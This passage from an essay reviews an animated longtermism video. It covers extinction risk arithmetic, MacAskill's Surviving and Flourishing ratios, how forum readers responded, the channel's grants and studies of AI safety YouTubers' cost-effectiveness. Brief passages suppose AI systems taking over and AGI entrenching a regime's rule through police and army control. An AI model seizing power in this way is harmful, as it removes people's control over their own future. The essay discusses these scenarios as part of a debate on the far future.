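Preventing extinction also requires us to know much less about the far future. We only have to believe that the future will be good on balance, whereas to improve the values of people in a million years, we would have to know which values will be good for them and how to pass them on. This is still a substantial assumption, but a pandemic that kills everyone is much easier to judge than a change in the size of the population. Writer could have answered the viewer's comment better with this example than with Shakespeare.

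Extinction is permanent, but avoiding it this century doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive later ones. Suppose humanity has a one-in-six chance of going extinct this century and in every century after it. On average, it will survive another five centuries. If we removed this century's risk completely, the average would rise to six, but the chance of humanity lasting a million years would still be practically nil. The average gain would also be one century for any other constant risk.

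In the podcast episode *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, Thorstad says he thinks that ignoring this background risk leads people to overestimate the value of reducing risk now. The usual answer is the time of perils hypothesis, that the danger is high now but will later fall to a very low level. If the risk fell to one in ten thousand per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries if it survived this one. Removing a one-in-six risk now would then gain about 1,700 centuries in expectation, rather than one.

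If new technology makes our time dangerous, and rapid technological change has to end, as Writer's third argument implies, the danger may end too. But the calculation about atoms allows thousands more years of growth, which could keep bringing new dangers. Longtermists therefore need another reason to expect safety soon, such as better defences or settlements on other planets.

MacAskill raised a different difficulty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that nobody replaces us. Someone who expects the replacements to do as well as humans should therefore value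 preventing extinction about 75 per cent less. These figures are guesses, but they show that we may need to compare the quality of different futures even when judging how much preventing extinction matters.

AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who says that takeover would be bad for the far future is predicting how good that civilisation would be. MacAskill argues that people who are willing to make this judgement can't consistently refuse to judge between different human futures.

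### Surviving and flourishing

By 2025, MacAskill was arguing that trajectory change deserved about as much attention as survival. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, calls the two aims Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid one, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

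He supposes that Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing 10 per cent, which is close to his own view. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to our chance of a future worth 10 per cent of the best, a gain of 2 per cent. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 90 percentage points of value with 80 per cent probability, a gain of 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

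| | Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from solving Surviving | Gain from solving Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's main example | 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| His middle example | 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| His most extreme example | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| Ord's more hopeful view | 83% | 50% | 8.3% | 41.7% | 5 |

The last row applies the same calculation to Ord's estimates. According to MacAskill's endnote, Ord thinks we have about an even chance of coming close to the best possible future if we avoid major catastrophe over the next few centuries. If the futures that fall short are worth anything, the ratio is below 5. So the case for Flourishing depends heavily on how far short of the best possible future we expect to fall, and nobody has good evidence about that.

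The ratio also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill considers tractability, or how much progress we can make, the strongest argument against his view. For this reason, he says only that the two aims are "in the same ballpark".

In Forethought's essay on lasting effects, MacAskill returns to the rolling ball and explains why it might stop. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and outsiders or new inventions upset their plans. AI could remove each of these obstacles to lasting rule. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in several places. If later versions drifted from the original goals, the government could reload the first version to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution.

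A regime wouldn't need all this at the start, because if it could secure power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill thinks America's founders could end up shaping the far future if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds their liberal values into the institutions that follow. He estimates that this century will settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

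This is a much better argument than the one in the video, because it describes how an effect could last. It also depends on AGI, which forecasters on Metaculus gave a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, on one definition. It is less clear that we can tell good effects from bad ones. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the case for lasting effects surprisingly robust but sees no evidence that they would change the future's expected value in a predictable way. This goes slightly too far. MacAskill gives reasons to expect a global dictatorship to be worse than the alternatives, since people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and nobody could make them listen to criticism. For many other choices, such as how to divide up the stars, the criticism is right.

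MacAskill's practical advice takes some account of this ignorance. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he recommends preventing AI-enabled dictatorship, slowing the most rapid phase of AI progress, and giving major new laws an expiry date. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, whereas Adams hoped America's institutions would last for thousands of years. MacAskill warns that many of his suggestions may be misguided or even harmful.

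## How effective altruists received the video and the channel

The 2022 video drew little response on the forums. Writer's post on the EA Forum received 12 points and had no comments as of June 2026, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading the forum. A post's points are its upvotes minus its downvotes, with experienced users' votes counting for more, so a handful of people could have produced that score.

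The post had a lot of competition. GreaterWrong lists 26 posts for 16 August 2022, with a median score of 15.5, slightly above the video's score. MacAskill's announcement of his book got 293 points and 68 comments. Among the other videos about the future posted that day, Kurzgesagt's film on the collapse of civilisation got 33 points and five comments. Primer's got 12 points and A Happier World's got 5, both without comments.

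The lack of comments doesn't show whether readers agreed. Many probably knew the arguments already and had nothing to add. Readers did comment when a post gave them something to argue about. An attempt to refute longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem, posted the same day, got only 3 points but 32 comments.

On LessWrong, the video had 7 points and one comment by April 2025, according to GreaterWrong. The comment was the complaint about cherry-picked examples, in which the commenter argued that the third claim "holds no water" because our ability to predict declines quickly with time. Nobody had replied, including Writer, who had invited objections.

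Forum votes are a poor guide to a video made for YouTube, as one effective altruist had explained to Writer in 2021. The videos should be judged by whether it would be good for people outside the movement to watch them and whether those people do watch them, and forum points are only weak evidence of either. The comments on the channel's earlier videos are more informative because people gave reasons.

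### The response to the 2021 video

The 2021 longtermism video got 25 points and 36 comments on the EA Forum, many of them replies from Writer. Several readers praised the animation, and one especially enjoyed the cartoon versions of Bostrom and Ord. But much of the discussion was about whether the channel might harm effective altruism's reputation.

Readers had raised this worry before the video, when Writer introduced the channel. One was afraid of linking effective altruism with rationality in public, because rationality tends to make enemies. Another warned that outreach to a general audience is hard to reverse, since a bad first impression can last for years. A third thought the channel looked confusing because it also had old videos of circuits built in Minecraft. Writer had made a working artificial neuron in Minecraft at 17, and said it would be "deeply deeply sad" if people found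 this unprofessional.

The most detailed critic of the 2021 video suggested that Writer ask which people a video attracts, which people it puts off, and whether effective altruists want them involved. The critic hadn't felt able to trust the earlier videos, but found this one much better. Another commenter strongly upvoted the forum post but declined to like the video on YouTube or show it to newcomers. Writer asked whether the video was doing more harm than good, and said the channel should be shut down if it did enough harm. The commenter then softened the criticism, saying Writer could have made a better video with a little more effort.

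Aaron Gertler, who had discussed longtermism with dozens of people, objected to the astronomical numbers. Gertler argued that making a flourishing life possible is a bargain at either a trillionth of a penny or a few cents, but that the higher price sounds less like a trick. Gertler would use the higher price if it made the argument even 10 per cent more convincing. Writer replied that a YouTube video has to avoid being boring, and was willing to accept more criticism in return for more engagement. Gertler answered that many people find gigantic numbers boring too.

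I think Gertler was right about this, since a smaller number does the same work.

 MacAskill's eighty trillion future people are already more than anyone can picture, and a sceptic has fewer assumptions to dispute.

Gertler also counted 12 characters in the animation who all looked white, including the people of 10,000 BC. Another commenter was sorry that Writer had hardly discussed trajectory change. This gap was more serious, because a viewer could conclude that longtermists care only about how many people will live and not how well.

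Writer took much of the criticism on board and later listed the changes:

- The videos got new titles, and thumbnails that looked less like clickbait.
- Writer removed a picture of an arm from the channel's cover image. It had red writing on it, which one reader had seen as cuts in the skin.
- The weaker of two Minecraft videos disappeared from public view.
- Writer deleted effective altruism from the channel's description and planned to mention the movement as little as possible, though expected to relax this rule eventually.

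The animator was also making the characters more diverse.

The 2022 script addresses two of the complaints. Writer talks about a thousand future people for each of us instead of 10^23 people alive at once, and the image of the rolling ball is about where civilisation ends up as well as whether it survives. But both ideas come from MacAskill's book, so Writer might have used them even without the forum's comments. The script also still contains some enormous numbers. It opens with a reference to the "trillions upon trillions of lives" of the earlier video, and later has the economy growing by a factor of 10^86.

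### The July video and the months after

The video about the most important century, released a few weeks before this one, drew a more substantial argument. One viewer loved the animation and said that without it they would have read Karnofsky's essays months later or not at all. But they found the content very unconvincing. They wanted to know how governments would react to such rapid change, and why we should expect AGI from current methods just because it is possible in theory.

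Another forum user replied by asking why AI that could already write 30 lines of code shouldn't eventually write 10,000. This was a good question, and AI systems have since gone far beyond 10,000 lines.

The viewer also asked what we would do differently if this were only the 17th most important century. The other user answered that if our century matters most, we should spend charitable money now rather than invest it for later. The viewer wasn't persuaded, because we have no older civilisations to show us how much to save for emergencies. The same question applies to the August video, where Writer argues that we live at an unusually influential time but says little about what to do with the influence.

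Another viewer found the July video too long and digressive. They had lost track of the point and needed a break halfway through. They suggested splitting the video into at least three.

In September 2022, *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (Writer, 2022) offered $5,000 for a script of up to 2,500 words on a longtermist subject. Nine animators or an outside studio would turn the winning script into a video of much higher quality than the channel's previous work. The announcement got 63 points, five times as many as the August video. Two months later, *What videos should Rational Animations make?* (Writer, 2022) asked effective altruists which topics would best serve a goal of their choice, and got 27 points. So forum users were interested in the channel, even if the August video attracted little interest.

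In a comment on the contest, Writer mentioned hoping to hire at least one fact-checker later. A fact-checker would have been useful for the longtermism videos, given their mistakes about Ord's estimate and the number of future people.

### Grants

Funders supported the channel far more than forum voters did. The first known grant came in April 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that help the movement grow. Writer used it for the animator's equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator.

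The channel's next funder was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In spring 2022, Writer complained on the forum that the fund had promised an answer by 20 April and hadn't sent one, but later confirmed that it had replied. The fund eventually gave the channel $400,000.

The largest known grant to the channel came from Open Philanthropy, which had already supported it in May 2023. In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended €2,740,000 (about $2.98 million) over two years for animated videos about AI and its risks, along with rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. Some sources instead give a figure of about €1.37 million, which is half the amount on the funder's own page and may be one year's share.

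These grants show that professional grant-makers thought the channel worth funding. They are weaker evidence of what grant-makers thought of the August 2022 video, since most of the money came later and was mainly for other subjects. The largest funder was also close to the channel's ideas. Karnofsky, the funder's co-head at the time, had reviewed the channel's July 2022 script, which was based on his essays.

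The channel's later growth is also weak evidence about a video on longtermism, because its focus has moved to AI safety.

### Was the channel good value?

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which channels achieve the most for their money. They were imitating GiveWell, which compares charities by cost-effectiveness and publishes its calculations. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

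views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

They then divide the total by the channel's costs. The first three terms give the minutes that people spend watching, and the other three are judgements about how much those minutes are worth:

- **Audience quality** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or resources.
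- **Fidelity** measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video on Miles's own channel.
- **Alignment** runs from −1, for the opposite of the message you want people to hear, to 1, for exactly that message.

Suppose a ten-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch 33 per cent of it on average. That is 330,000 viewer-minutes. Multiplying by an audience quality of 4, a fidelity of 0.4 and an alignment of 1 gives 528,000 adjusted minutes. If the video cost $10,000, it produced about 53 adjusted minutes per dollar.

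Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they estimated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and that YouTube advertising would buy about 8.

Rational Animations came eighth, mainly because of its cost. Abramovitch and Chen first found $2.785 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, which is less than the funder now lists for its 2024 grant alone. The channel then told them that it had received $4,395,132 in grants from all sources. Abramovitch wrote that Rational Animations had spent more than all the other channels combined.

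Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, was surprised by the result. He pointed out that Rational Animations had the most views of any channel on the list, and considered its production quality among the highest. He objected in particular to the audience scores, which were 4 for Rational Animations and 12 for Miles. He thought people named Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face, not because his audience is three times as valuable.

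Abramovitch replied that Rational Animations also ranked eighth without any quality adjustments, so the audience score couldn't explain its position. He had asked about 50 people about their favourite AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. His reply defends the ranking well, but it doesn't settle how to divide credit between Miles and Rational Animations, because Miles has also narrated for the channel and some of the people he influenced may have heard him there.

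The data were rough too. Trazzi, whose own channels were in the ranking, said the viewer-minutes for his short videos were wrong by a factor of ten. Miles said the study had overstated his funding about threefold and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. By his calculation, his cost-effectiveness was at least 12 times higher than the published figure. Rational Animations had confirmed its own costs, so its position is less likely to result from a similar error, though mistakes about other channels could still move it up or down.

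### What watch time leaves out

Several forum users criticised the use of viewer-minutes as the measure. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the longer video produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million, if everyone watches to the end). Michael Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. When he recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, Rational Animations did slightly worse, coming ninth out of ten with about five views per dollar.

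A more basic problem is that people can watch a video without changing their minds. The viewer who found the July video very unconvincing still added to its watch time. One commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

Surveys could measure changed beliefs more directly. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, said that it had surveyed people who saw its media work and that, on average, 22 per cent came to see AI as an existential risk and still held that view later. Researchers could run a similar survey for the August 2022 video, asking viewers before they watch it and again a few months later whether we can predictably improve the far future.

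Trazzi proposed counting actions instead. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025), he describes a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI, the campaign group that provides the email tool, and got 1.4 million views. Based on conversations with both organisations, Trazzi believes this video led to far fewer emails.

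The comparison is a little unfair, because the entire Siliconversations video was about sending emails. Trazzi himself warns that counting immediate actions may be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. Abramovitch and Chen agree that actions matter, but Abramovitch counts minutes because he thinks people need to watch a lot before they act.

No one has applied either method to the August 2022 video separately. Abramovitch and Chen assessed the whole channel as a source of AI safety videos, and Writer mentions AI only once in the video's script. The closest equivalent to Trazzi's measure would be the number of viewers who followed the links in the description to buy MacAskill's book or donate to the Longtermism Fund.
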